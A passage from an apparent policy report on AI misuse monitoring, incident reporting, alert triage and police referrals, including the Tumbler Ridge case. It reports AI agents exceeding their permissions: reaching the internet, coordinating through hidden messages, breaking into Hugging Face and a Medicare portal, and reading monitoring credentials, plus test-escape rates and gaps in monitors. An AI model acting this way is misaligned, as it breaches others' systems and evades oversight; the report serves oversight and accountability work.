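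A common format would make reports comparable, though it cannot settle what counts as a reportable incident. The institute observes that the summer's disclosures each gave a different level of detail, and asks what a standard form should contain. At a minimum, the form could include the model version, the dates the incident began and was discovered, the systems affected, the evidence, and the number of runs or uses in which the fault could have occurred. Regulators could all use the same form even if their reporting thresholds differ.

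There is less agreement about who should collect the forms. Bollinger and colleagues propose a federated international body, independent of AI developers and funded from outside the industry, with agreements to obtain data from cloud companies and other infrastructure providers. In a federated design, members can keep their raw records and send only findings, so one theft would not expose all the records. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. An industry body could probably start sooner and would have better access to technical staff, but it would depend on the companies whose failures it might need to publicise.

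### The dispute over mandatory reporting

Supporters of mandatory reporting can point to how the public learned of the summer's incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, attributes this public knowledge to independent research and to disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Existing legal duties contributed little. OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing incidents that month, but an analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* pointed out that the process is internal and voluntary.

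Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders may investigate. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents, rules on what data developers must preserve, and mandatory reports of near misses, including those in training and internal use.

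The Frontier Model Forum replies that broad duties would make important reports harder to find among trivial ones, and that voluntary channels are better for near misses and early warnings. It also says companies will share less if a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty. The Forum represents companies that would have to report, but its concern about volume is valid. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. If a regulator had ten investigators who each closed 20 reports a day, they would need 100 working days to close 20,000.

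The number of reports that a reporting duty produces depends mainly on its trigger. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of adversarial tests that it could not complete without escaping. If every attempt were reportable, 100,000 such runs would produce 1,500 reports. If the trigger were unauthorised access to somebody else's system, Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs would have produced three reports. LawAI proposes triggers of this kind, which are based on observable events and do not require a developer to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased.

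For near misses, a developer could instead describe each new type once and then report only how often it occurred and over how many runs, so that a regulator could calculate the rate and see whether it was rising. This would preserve the early warnings that GovAI wants without requiring a separate report for each failed escape.

Even when there are few reports, they can contain too little information to be useful. California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use. Another developer could not use this to test its own models, and the law does not authorise the state to send it the report. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary with the details anonymised and combined. LawAI recommends that the state be able to demand records and publish its findings, and that developers keep the evidence for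 five years. An investigator could use the tool calls and permissions in the original logs to establish how an agent escaped, and other developers could check whether their agents can do the same.

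## Deciding which alerts to act on when investigators are few

A provider has more alerts than its staff can read. The hypothetical provider with 10 million conversations a day still has about 1,085 alerts a day after two automated checks, and about 86 of them are real. If it has 15 investigators who each close 20 cases a day, they can review only 300 of those alerts, so the number of real cases they find depends on which ones they open.

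| How the provider picks 300 cases a day | Real cases among them |
|---|---|
| Conversations at random | 0.003, or about one every 11 months |
| Alerts at random | About 24 |
| Ranked alerts, if 70% of the real ones reach the top 300 | About 60 |

With detection and ranking, investigators find about 20,000 times as many harmful conversations per review as they would by reading at random, so 15 people can usefully monitor 10 million conversations. But of the 100 harmful conversations, the automated checks miss about 14, and another 26 or so are in alerts that nobody opens because there are too few investigators.

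A more precise detector has much the same effect as hiring more investigators. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In early tests with partners, it flagged 48% fewer images but found just as many abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). A similar improvement would cut the invented provider's alerts from 1,085 to about 564, so 300 picked at random would include about 46 real cases instead of 24.

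### A rule for ranking alerts

A team that wants to prevent as much harm as possible in a working day should start with the alerts that offer the most prevention per minute of work:

priority = probability that the alert is real × harm that action would still prevent ÷ review time

The table applies the rule to four invented alerts, with the harm from one spam account counted as 1.

| Alert | Probability that it is real | Harm that action would still prevent | Review time | Priority |
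|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud in progress | 60% | 20 | 20 minutes | 0.60 |
| Possible planning of a violent attack | 2% | 1,000 | 40 minutes | 0.50 |
| Spam account | 95% | 1 | 5 minutes | 0.19 |
| Investment fraud that ended last month | 95% | 2 | 20 minutes | 0.10 |

The possible attack ranks above the spam account even though 49 out of 50 such alerts are false. The finished fraud ranks last because closing the account can't return the money. Its victims may still deserve help, but they can wait longer than people who are about to pay.

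The rule's weakness is the harm estimate. If the team valued the possible attack at 300 instead of 1,000, its priority would fall to 0.15, below the spam. A large enough harm estimate could put even the least likely catastrophe ahead of every other alert. The provider should therefore set harm values for each category in advance and reserve some hours for each serious category. It can check the probabilities more easily, because if they are accurate, about one in 50 alerts rated at 2% should turn out to be real.

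A quick first look can change the order of alerts a lot. Suppose investigators can dismiss 80% of the false alarms about violence after five minutes of reading, without dismissing any real case. The average review then takes about 14 minutes instead of 40, and the priority of violence alerts nearly triples. Investigators can also save time by treating linked accounts as a single case, as with the 29 accounts of the political news operation in Bangladesh.

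Some serious categories are small enough for investigators to examine every case. Anthropic identified roughly 35 biology research efforts in 30 days, or just over one a day, so a specialist team could study each closely without neglecting much else.

### Why queues grow so quickly

Even a well-ranked alert may wait, and the harm continues in the meantime. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. If u is the load, the share of the reviewer's time that the cases require, then:

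average wait = u ÷ (1 − u) × average review time

An investigator who closes 20 cases in an eight-hour day spends 24 minutes on each.

| Load | Average wait, in review times | At 24 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 24 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 1.6 hours |
| 95% | 19 | 7.6 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 39.6 hours, or about five working days |

Raising a reviewer's load from 80% to 95% of capacity adds only 19% more cases but makes the wait almost five times as long. Cases arrive unevenly, and a reviewer with little spare time takes very long to clear the backlog from a busy morning. When several reviewers share a queue, cases wait less at the same load, but the wait still rises steeply as the load approaches 100%. Cutting the team because some investigators are idle may therefore greatly increase detection delay.

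Reviewing urgent cases first delays the others only slightly. Suppose a tenth of cases are urgent and incoming cases take up 95% of review capacity. Putting the urgent ones first cuts their average wait from 19 review times to about one and raises the average wait for the rest from 19 to 21. This works only if few cases count as urgent.

When alerts arrive faster than investigators can review them, the queue grows without limit. The invented provider receives 1,085 alerts a day and reviews 300, so if it left the rest open, it would have about 5,500 unread alerts after a week. It has to close most low-ranked alerts without human review, and it should do so by a written rule, so that it doesn't ignore alerts just because they are at the bottom of a list.

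Suppose the provider decides that 240 alerts a day need a person, which is 80% of the team's capacity of 300. A widely reported attack then prompts imitators and worried conversations, and the number doubles to 480 for five days. The team falls behind by 180 alerts a day and ends with a backlog of 900. Once the number returns to 240, the team can clear only 60 of these a day, so catching up takes another 15 days. Nine trained reserves could have prevented the backlog. They could come from other safety teams, but they need training and access to the secure review system before the emergency.

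### From a warning to the police

Software can respond immediately to alerts that no investigator will open, if a mistaken response does little harm. In the ranked example, 785 alerts go unread each day, and about 26 of them are real. If the provider suspended every account behind those alerts for a day, it would suspend about 29 innocent users for each offender, so a warning is easier to justify than a suspension.

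| Response | When it fits | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Weak evidence, or a first minor violation | Irritation; a real offender learns that the provider is watching |
| Restriction, such as a short suspension or a less capable model | Repeated signals, or serious harm possible before a review | Lost work, usually for a short time |
| Ban | A reviewer has confirmed a serious or repeated violation | Lost access and records until an appeal succeeds |
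| Notice to a victim | Someone can protect themselves if they know | Needless fear, and exposure of the user's private conversations |
| Referral to the police | Someone may be in physical danger | A search or an arrest, which the provider cannot undo |

OpenAI has introduced several of these steps. The Indian Express reports that a user who asks ChatGPT for sexual material involving children now sees a warning that points to specialist help and loses access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations lead to a permanent ban. In October 2026, the company announced that in cases involving violence, ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation on its own, and repeated episodes could lead to a temporary suspension. Parents may receive a notice if a teenager's account is suspended for violence, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

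The last two responses in the table, a notice and a referral, depend on whether someone is in danger, while a ban depends on whether someone broke the provider's rules. The owner of a stolen access key needs a notice despite having done nothing wrong, and a prolific spammer may deserve a ban but not a referral to the police. A provider that treats the responses as increasingly harsh punishments may stop at a ban because it is the strongest action within its own service.

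### Random checks and deterrence

If offenders know that the provider reviews only high-ranked alerts, they have a reason to keep their activity just below the cutoff. Randomly checking a few lower-ranked alerts means they can't be sure of avoiding review, and it may deter some people from breaking the rules at all. Game theorists began studying such "inspection games" in the 1960s to work out how many inspections an arms-control treaty would need.

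In a small version of this problem, one customer decides each week whether to resell access against the rules, and one provider decides whether to check the account.

| | Provider checks | Provider does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer resells | Customer loses $300; provider spends $5 | Customer gains $100; provider loses $50 |
| Customer complies | Customer gains nothing; provider spends $5 | Neither gains or loses |

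If the provider checks with probability q, reselling brings the customer an average of 100(1 − q) − 300q dollars a week. This is zero when q is 25%, so at any higher rate of checking, reselling loses money on average. If checks detected only half of violations, the provider would have to check twice as often.

When customers comply, checks waste money, so the provider stops checking and reselling becomes profitable again. Neither side can therefore settle on a fixed choice. In the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the provider checks 25% of the time and the customer resells 10% of the time. At that resale rate, a $5 check prevents an expected loss of $5 (10% of $50), so the provider does equally well whether or not it checks.

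In this game, a harsher penalty reduces how often the provider needs to check, but not how often the customer resells, which depends only on the provider's costs. If the customer stood to lose $900 instead of $300, the provider would need to check only 10% of the time, but the customer would still resell 10% of the time. The provider can do better by committing to a checking rate in advance. With the $300 penalty, reselling no longer pays if the provider announces a rate slightly above 25% and customers believe it will keep to that rate even when the checks find nothing. An outside auditor who confirmed the rate would make the promise more believable.

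This kind of deterrence can't cover a whole chatbot service, because the team's 300 daily reviews give a random conversation a 0.003% chance of being checked. If the team spent all its time on random checks, it could check 25% of 8,400 accounts each week. That could be enough to deter misuse in a trusted-access programme, whose members also have something to lose.

Deterrence fails when the penalty is small compared with the gain. If a banned reseller could replace the account for $10, the provider would have to check 91% of the time to deter reselling. Deterrence also fails when the penalty falls on someone else, as when a criminal uses a stolen key. A person who does not expect to survive an attack has little to fear from losing an account. The threat of a ban also cannot prevent accidental faults.

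### The Tumbler Ridge case

When deterrence fails, preventing harm depends on how people respond to what the monitor has found. DW reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

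O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned it, but the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" and so did not refer it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

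This case would count as a success in a report on recall or the number of bans, because the system correctly flagged the account, people confirmed the flag, and the provider closed the account. OpenAI has also had a warning about its own agents that did not prevent harm, when employees noticed worrying signs in them weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Accounts of the decision differ on how far the reviewers supported contacting the police. Roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm critical of OpenAI. British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit it filed in California in September, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler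 Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Reviewers often disagree about borderline cases, but if leaders overruled their own review team, better detection or more investigators would not have helped.

No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI has refused to give the province the conversations and has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia. The plaintiffs say that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but nobody can know what the police would have found or done if called in June, eight months before the attack.

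The ban also had a limited effect, because the attacker opened a second account. O'Leary says that OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but that it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. That account remained in use until the day of the attack, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. OpenAI has not said whether its systems ever flagged the account, so it is unclear whether the company failed to detect a known risk or had another chance to respond. In either case, a provider that bans someone for violence should search for their other accounts, because it otherwise loses sight of a person it has just judged to be dangerous.

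### The change of policy

The old test required a threat to be both credible and imminent. Requiring imminence suits an emergency, but the attack came eight months after the ban. So a careful reviewer in June could have correctly decided that nothing was imminent and still left a dangerous person unreported.

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary says OpenAI has made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers no longer need a user to state the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company says it would now refer the account it banned in June. It also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for keeping these promises, according to BetaKit's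 *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

The letter says work on the criteria began "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. If so, applying the new criteria to old cases might have brought the June account back to a reviewer in time. CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) reports that the government later asked OpenAI to re-examine the cases it had already flagged. A provider that changes a threshold should plan for such a review, which can add months of old cases to the queue at once. The provider can rank these cases by the same rule, since an old threat may still be preventable.

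OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current procedure. Reviewers consider a flagged conversation in context, along with relevant patterns in the user's behaviour. They may dismiss it, ban the account or escalate it, and users can appeal against a ban. A smaller group of cases gets an in-depth investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess overall risk. OpenAI still notifies the police only when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others, so the effect of the change depends on how reviewers interpret "imminent".

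OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026, or about two a day, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI reported this figure itself and gave none for earlier quarters. It also did not say how many referrals led to arrests or which countries received them, so the number alone does not show that the new criteria work better.

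### Should providers refer more cases?

One reason for a lower threshold is that a mistaken referral may frighten an innocent person, while a missed one may lead to several deaths. If a correct referral prevents 99 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes, the provider should refer any case with more than a 1% chance of being real. The police may also know of a firearm or earlier calls to the same address, which would let them recognise a danger that the provider could not see from the conversation alone.

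One of OpenAI's referrals may have saved a child's life, but it also led to the detention of a man whose lawyer denies his guilt. The man, a farmer in Brazil, allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo recounts that OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer says that OpenAI handed over only the man's side of the conversation. A referral should include both sides, because the chatbot's replies may show whether the user was inventing a story or had come to believe one.

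Opponents of a lower threshold expect many more mistakes. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia quoted by CityNews, points to parents flagged over photographs of their children in the bath and innocent people stuck on no-fly lists. According to Edelson, OpenAI has argued that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes users' anger when the company admitted earlier that it might report them. If angry or frightened users stop confiding in a chatbot, the provider loses its chance to direct them to help.

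Another objection to reporting is that it would produce too many reports. A YouTube executive told the public inquiry into the 2024 Southport attack in England that it would be impractical to report everything the company removes as hate speech, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's lawyer questioned whether the police would really not want such information. YouTube's argument is sound for all hate speech, but it barely applies to a much smaller category such as apparent plans to kill someone.

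Large numbers of reports are manageable when the evidence is clear and someone sorts it. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The center is a US clearing house that passes reports on to the police. An abusive image is usually evidence of a crime in itself, but a violent message may be fiction, anger or a plan. A clearing house for threats would therefore need people trained to assess them, and it would have its own queue of reports to review.

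The average quality of referrals is a poor guide to where the threshold should be. Suppose a provider makes 200 referrals in three months, of which 100 are real. It then lowers the threshold and makes 2,000, of which 160 are real. The proportion that are real falls from 50% to 8%, but the additional 1,800 referrals include only 60 real cases, so the police investigate 29 innocent people for each additional dangerous one. People would disagree about whether that is acceptable to prevent a school shooting, but they need these figures to argue about it properly.

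A lower threshold is easier to defend for investigating a threat than for sending officers to someone's home. The provider could have a specialist examine any credible threat, even one that gives no date, and keep the case open after banning the user. It could then ask a police unit with mental-health training to check the user's name against its records before anyone visits. This still exposes an innocent user to the police, so the provider would have to tell the unit how uncertain it is.

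OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to including particular figures. The most useful figure would be the share of borderline referrals that turned out to be real, which OpenAI can calculate only if the police tell it what they found.

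## Where monitored use meets unmonitored use

A provider can refer a dangerous user to the police only if that user's conversations reach its monitors. People who run a model on their own computer, buy access from a reseller or divide their work among several companies may never appear in any provider's review queue. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began inside AI companies, in training and test runs that customer monitoring did not cover. In each of these cases the provider misses some of the evidence, but someone else often has part of it.

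### Open-weight and self-hosted models

When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't see what they ask or who they are. The developer also can't block a request, close an account or withdraw a faulty version. If the developer found that the model left allergies out of patient summaries, it could publish a correction, but a hospital that missed the announcement would keep using the old copy.

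Self-hosted use can still be monitored. A bank that runs a model on its own servers can log every request and catch an employee who misuses it, although nobody combines its logs with those of other banks. Many people also use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can see as much as a provider and could run similar classifiers.

A model's size limits who can run it privately. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes and would need 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own that many, so most who wanted to run the larger model would have to rent the chips, and a cloud host would at least know that somebody had rented them.

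Outsiders can get a rough idea of private use from download counts and internet scans. Download counts are imprecise because one copy may serve thousands of users, and one company's software may download the same model every night. Scans find self-hosted models that answer requests from strangers, but they miss servers behind a firewall, may count a server twice if its address changes, and don't reveal what people ask. They are more useful for finding owners who need a warning, because strangers can misuse an open server at the owner's expense.

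### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Requests from zero-retention customers still pass through the provider's computers, so the provider can check each one as it arrives. But it can't link this week's requests to last month's, and when it learns of a new kind of misuse, it can't search old conversations for earlier cases.

A provider could narrow this gap without storing any text by keeping only a row of ones and zeros for each account, as Magnet does, though some contracts would forbid even that. The customer could also keep the logs itself and agree to search them whenever the provider describes a new kind of misuse. This works if the offender is one of the customer's employees or users, but not if it is the customer itself, because nobody else has the records.

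### Resellers, cloud platforms and divided work

An honest reseller, such as a software company that builds a model into its product, knows its own users but may send all their requests to the provider under one account. A cloud platform that sells the provider's model is in a similar position. If the reseller labels each request with a code that identifies the end user without naming them, the provider can tell users apart and block one of them instead of cutting off the whole product. A covert reseller has no reason to supply honest codes, so the provider still has to look for covert resale by other means.

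One person who uses a model directly, through a cloud platform, and inside a product may look like three people to the provider. The problem is worse when the person also uses competitors' models, as a Chinese influence operator did in a case OpenAI investigated.

Suppose a harmful project needs five components, and each provider flags any user who collects three from it. A user could get two components from one provider, two from another and one from a third without being flagged, and the project's target may be the first outsider with a chance of seeing the whole project. If the providers lowered the threshold to two, two of them would flag this user, but they would also flag many more honest users. They could instead compare their records of users below the threshold, but that would mean sharing information about people who had not reached the threshold at any provider, nearly all of them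 innocent.

### Hugging Face and the warnings before the attack

Companies often switch off safeguards when they test a model for dangerous abilities, to learn what it can do without them. The technical report on the Hugging Face attack says the models under test lacked the cyber safeguards and automatic review used in OpenAI's products. It also claims that the production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a suitable monitor but was not running it on these tests. A test can run without blocks and still have a monitor that alerts a person, because an alert doesn't change what the model can do.

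The table combines OpenAI's dates with two from Hugging Face's side. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's report. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days later, it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed |
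|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity that leads back to a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal service fails, and an investigation finds that an intruder had administrator control of it | OpenAI's incident responders; tests resume on 7 July |
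| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The public |
| 19 July | Suspicious activity appears in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and begins containment | OpenAI |

OpenAI therefore had three warnings before the attack, the first more than six weeks earlier. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone quote the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. One team had seen an agent use it in May, and the on-call staff had found it in June, but nobody had combined the observations.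 Wide-area monitoring is meant to solve the same problem between companies.

The decision of 27 June is more understandable than it seems in hindsight, because signs of hacking are normal in a test that asks agents to hack, so an alert about them is weak evidence of a fault. A better indicator is activity outside the boundary of the test, such as a connection to a system that is not part of the exercise. Such connections should be rare even when the agents do exactly what the test asks.

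Between 16 and 19 July, Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown agent, and OpenAI had its agents' records but did not know they had attacked anyone. The delay probably mattered, because on 19 July the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security-monitoring tool (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). If OpenAI had checked its tests when Hugging Face announced the attack, it might have stopped the agents three days earlier. Any company that runs hacking tests could easily adopt this check. It should also keep its monitors and their logs where the agents under test cannot reach them.

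### The Medicare portal

An agent entered an Australian government portal after OpenAI asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to the statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The task was not a hacking test, so a company that monitored only its cyber tests would have missed this case.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament. The agent entered the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

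| Stage, in Australian time | Duration |
|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's first known record of it (19 June to 12 August) | 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal (to 10 September) | 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's first look at it (to 11 September) | 1.5 days |
| From that first look to taking the portal offline (to 15 September) | 4 days |

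OpenAI's two stages took 83 of the roughly 88 days. Better live monitoring could have shortened the first stage, but the second required only a decision to tell the victim. OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public, and it apologised for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, but the timeline shows no alert there before OpenAI's email. In that email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, though it still said that the model had not accessed any patient's records. A victim therefore needs to search its own logs, as Services Australia did, even when a provider has explained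 what happened.

OpenAI's statement covered three other Australian bodies, and the cases differ in seriousness. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to bypass access controls, and the data they downloaded appear to have been public. At a Victorian health agency, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this was meant to be accessible. Only a system's owner can determine that, so a provider can't produce a final count of incidents from its logs alone.

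### What later searches found

OpenAI found the Australian cases after the Hugging Face attack led it to examine older activity. Anthropic then searched 141,006 test runs and found the six that had reached three outside organisations. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In Anthropic's cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection on.

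Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 runs at random, it would have had a 96% chance of finding none of the six. A company looking for such rare events therefore has to screen every run automatically.

The Institute for Security and Technology examined the OpenAI and Anthropic cases and a British government test, and found that all of them lacked real-time monitoring. OpenAI had not yet revealed the alert of 27 June, which indicates that it had some live security monitoring but failed to use it to stop the agents. In the British test, the last check on the agent with the invented identities was someone outside the laboratory, the software project's maintainer, who recognised the attempt and refused the code.

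Searching old records is slow and expensive. OpenAI says it has 50 petabytes to review at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. On 29 September, the review found that agents had accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public bushfire data in June, at least 91 days earlier. OpenAI informed the state after a 48-hour review, much sooner than it had informed Services Australia. Live monitoring also costs money, but it can detect an intrusion while there is still time to stop it.

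In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a further check, a pilot in which four outside organisations that study AI models (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate OpenAI's monitoring systems and other safeguards. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest and publication. Their work could show whether the monitors now cover training and tests as well as customers. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, even though laboratories moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer.

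The gap in monitoring internal tests should be the easiest of these to close. The company owns the computers, can record every action and usually has no customer's privacy to protect. The main obstacles are cost and reluctance to interrupt a test.

### When misuse moves out of view

Better monitoring of one service can also push offenders towards others. The share of all harmful use that monitors catch is:

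overall detection = coverage × recall

Suppose people misuse AI in 1,000 cases a month. Monitors see 60% of the cases and catch 85% of those, or 51% of the total. A third of the monitored offenders, responsible for 200 cases, then leave. The table compares the results if they switch to an unmonitored model and if they give up.

| | Before | They switch to an unmonitored model | They give up |
|---|---|---|---|
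| All harmful cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Cases that monitors see | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Cases that monitors catch | 510 | 340 | 340 |
| Measured recall | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Share of all cases that monitors catch | 51% | 34% | 42.5% |
| Cases that escape | 490 | 660 | 460 |

The provider sees the same numbers in the last two columns. In both, it catches a third fewer cases than before and its recall is still 85%, which it could report as successful deterrence. But if the offenders have switched models, 170 more cases escape than before.

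Recall stays the same only if the people who leave are as easy to detect as those who stay. Careful offenders may leave first, so a rise in recall can be a sign that coverage is getting worse. If the 200 cases that left monitored use included all 90 that the monitors used to miss, measured recall would rise to 100%, while the share of all misuse that monitors catch would fall from 51% to 40%.

A provider that improves its detector should account for misuse that moves out of view in response. Raising recall from 85% to 95% increases overall detection from 51% to 57% if no misuse moves, but the gain disappears if a little over 10% of the monitored misuse does.

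Switching also has drawbacks for offenders, who may have to set up their own system or settle for a weaker model. If monitors stop all the harm in the cases they catch, the provider used to stop 85% of the harm from those 200 cases, so switching would have to cut the harm these offenders can do by 85% to leave the public no worse off. That could happen when a plan requires a leading model, but it seems unlikely for spam. Monitoring is still worth continuing, because even after the switch 660 cases escape, compared with 1,000 with no monitoring.

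Nobody knows how much misuse moves this way. Anthropic's investigations show operators returning through new accounts, which a provider can observe, but someone who switches to a downloaded open-weight model disappears from the provider's records. Data from outside the provider can help. If a provider catches a third fewer fraudsters but banks report as much fraud of the same kind as before, the fraudsters have probably moved, though banks also see plenty of fraud that doesn't involve AI.

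### What cloud hosts can see

Cloud hosts are well placed to see some of the use that AI providers lose sight of. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing power should protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. It compares this role to that of banks and airlines, which already keep records and verify identities for regulators.

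A host can probably use the billing and basic hardware data it already has to work out how much computing a customer consumes and whether the customer is training a large model or running one. But it can't verify which data the customer trained on or whether they ran a particular safety test without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data while a computer processes them, could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

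The proposal is for overseeing the few customers who build the most advanced systems, in projects that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. It would do much less against ordinary misuse. Suppose a fraudster sends 100,000 messages a day of 500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens. One rented chip that produces 1,000 tokens a second can generate 86 million a day. From usage records alone, the host could not tell this customer from a small business renting one chip.

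The records are much more useful after somebody reports an attack. If the target gives the host the attacking server's network address and the time of the attack, the host can look up who was renting the server and contact the customer or suspend the machine. A host that had verified the customer's identity could do this faster and with fewer mistakes. The host would need a lawful procedure for such requests, since someone could pose as a victim to find out who runs a website.

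Heim and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. First, customers may move to countries with looser rules, which is displacement again, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. Second, some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have close partnerships with the largest hosts. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by treating its own use as internal, but even if the rules applied, the host would be a poor substitute for an independent observer.

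### Identity checks, targets and shared indicators

Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return, but they burden everyone else. Suppose a million honest people and 100 banned offenders apply for accounts. If the checks stop half of the offenders and wrongly reject one honest applicant in 1,000, they turn away 1,000 honest people to stop 50 offenders. That may be acceptable for advanced biology tools or large amounts of rented computing power, but it is hard to justify for help with a school essay. The checks also do nothing about stolen keys or models that people run at home.

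Detection by targets works across all these boundaries, because a target doesn't need to know where the model ran. Hugging Face detected intruding agents that came from a company's internal test, and it could have detected an open-weight model the same way. However, its success may be unusual. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Hugging Face is an AI company that uses AI in its own defences, and that similar intrusions could easily have done more damage elsewhere. At the Medicare portal, for example, apparently no one noticed anything.

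Targets may also prefer to keep an incident quiet. After OpenAI's email, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask the company not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have had good reasons, such as needing time to repair the portal. But other agencies could not search their own logs for a problem they had not heard about. Some misuse, such as planning a weapon or harming a vulnerable user, has no outside target with logs to search, or has one only when it is too late.

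Shared indicators help connect these partial views. A description of an attack can help a provider find its own agents, a host identify the customer involved, and other potential victims know what to look for in their logs. Verified identifiers for agents would help even more. If the requests that reached Hugging Face had carried OpenAI's digital signature, Hugging Face would have known on the first day whom to call. But agents that escape a test, or that criminals send, may not use such signatures, so a missing signature would prove little.

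### Must advanced AI pass through a few hosts?

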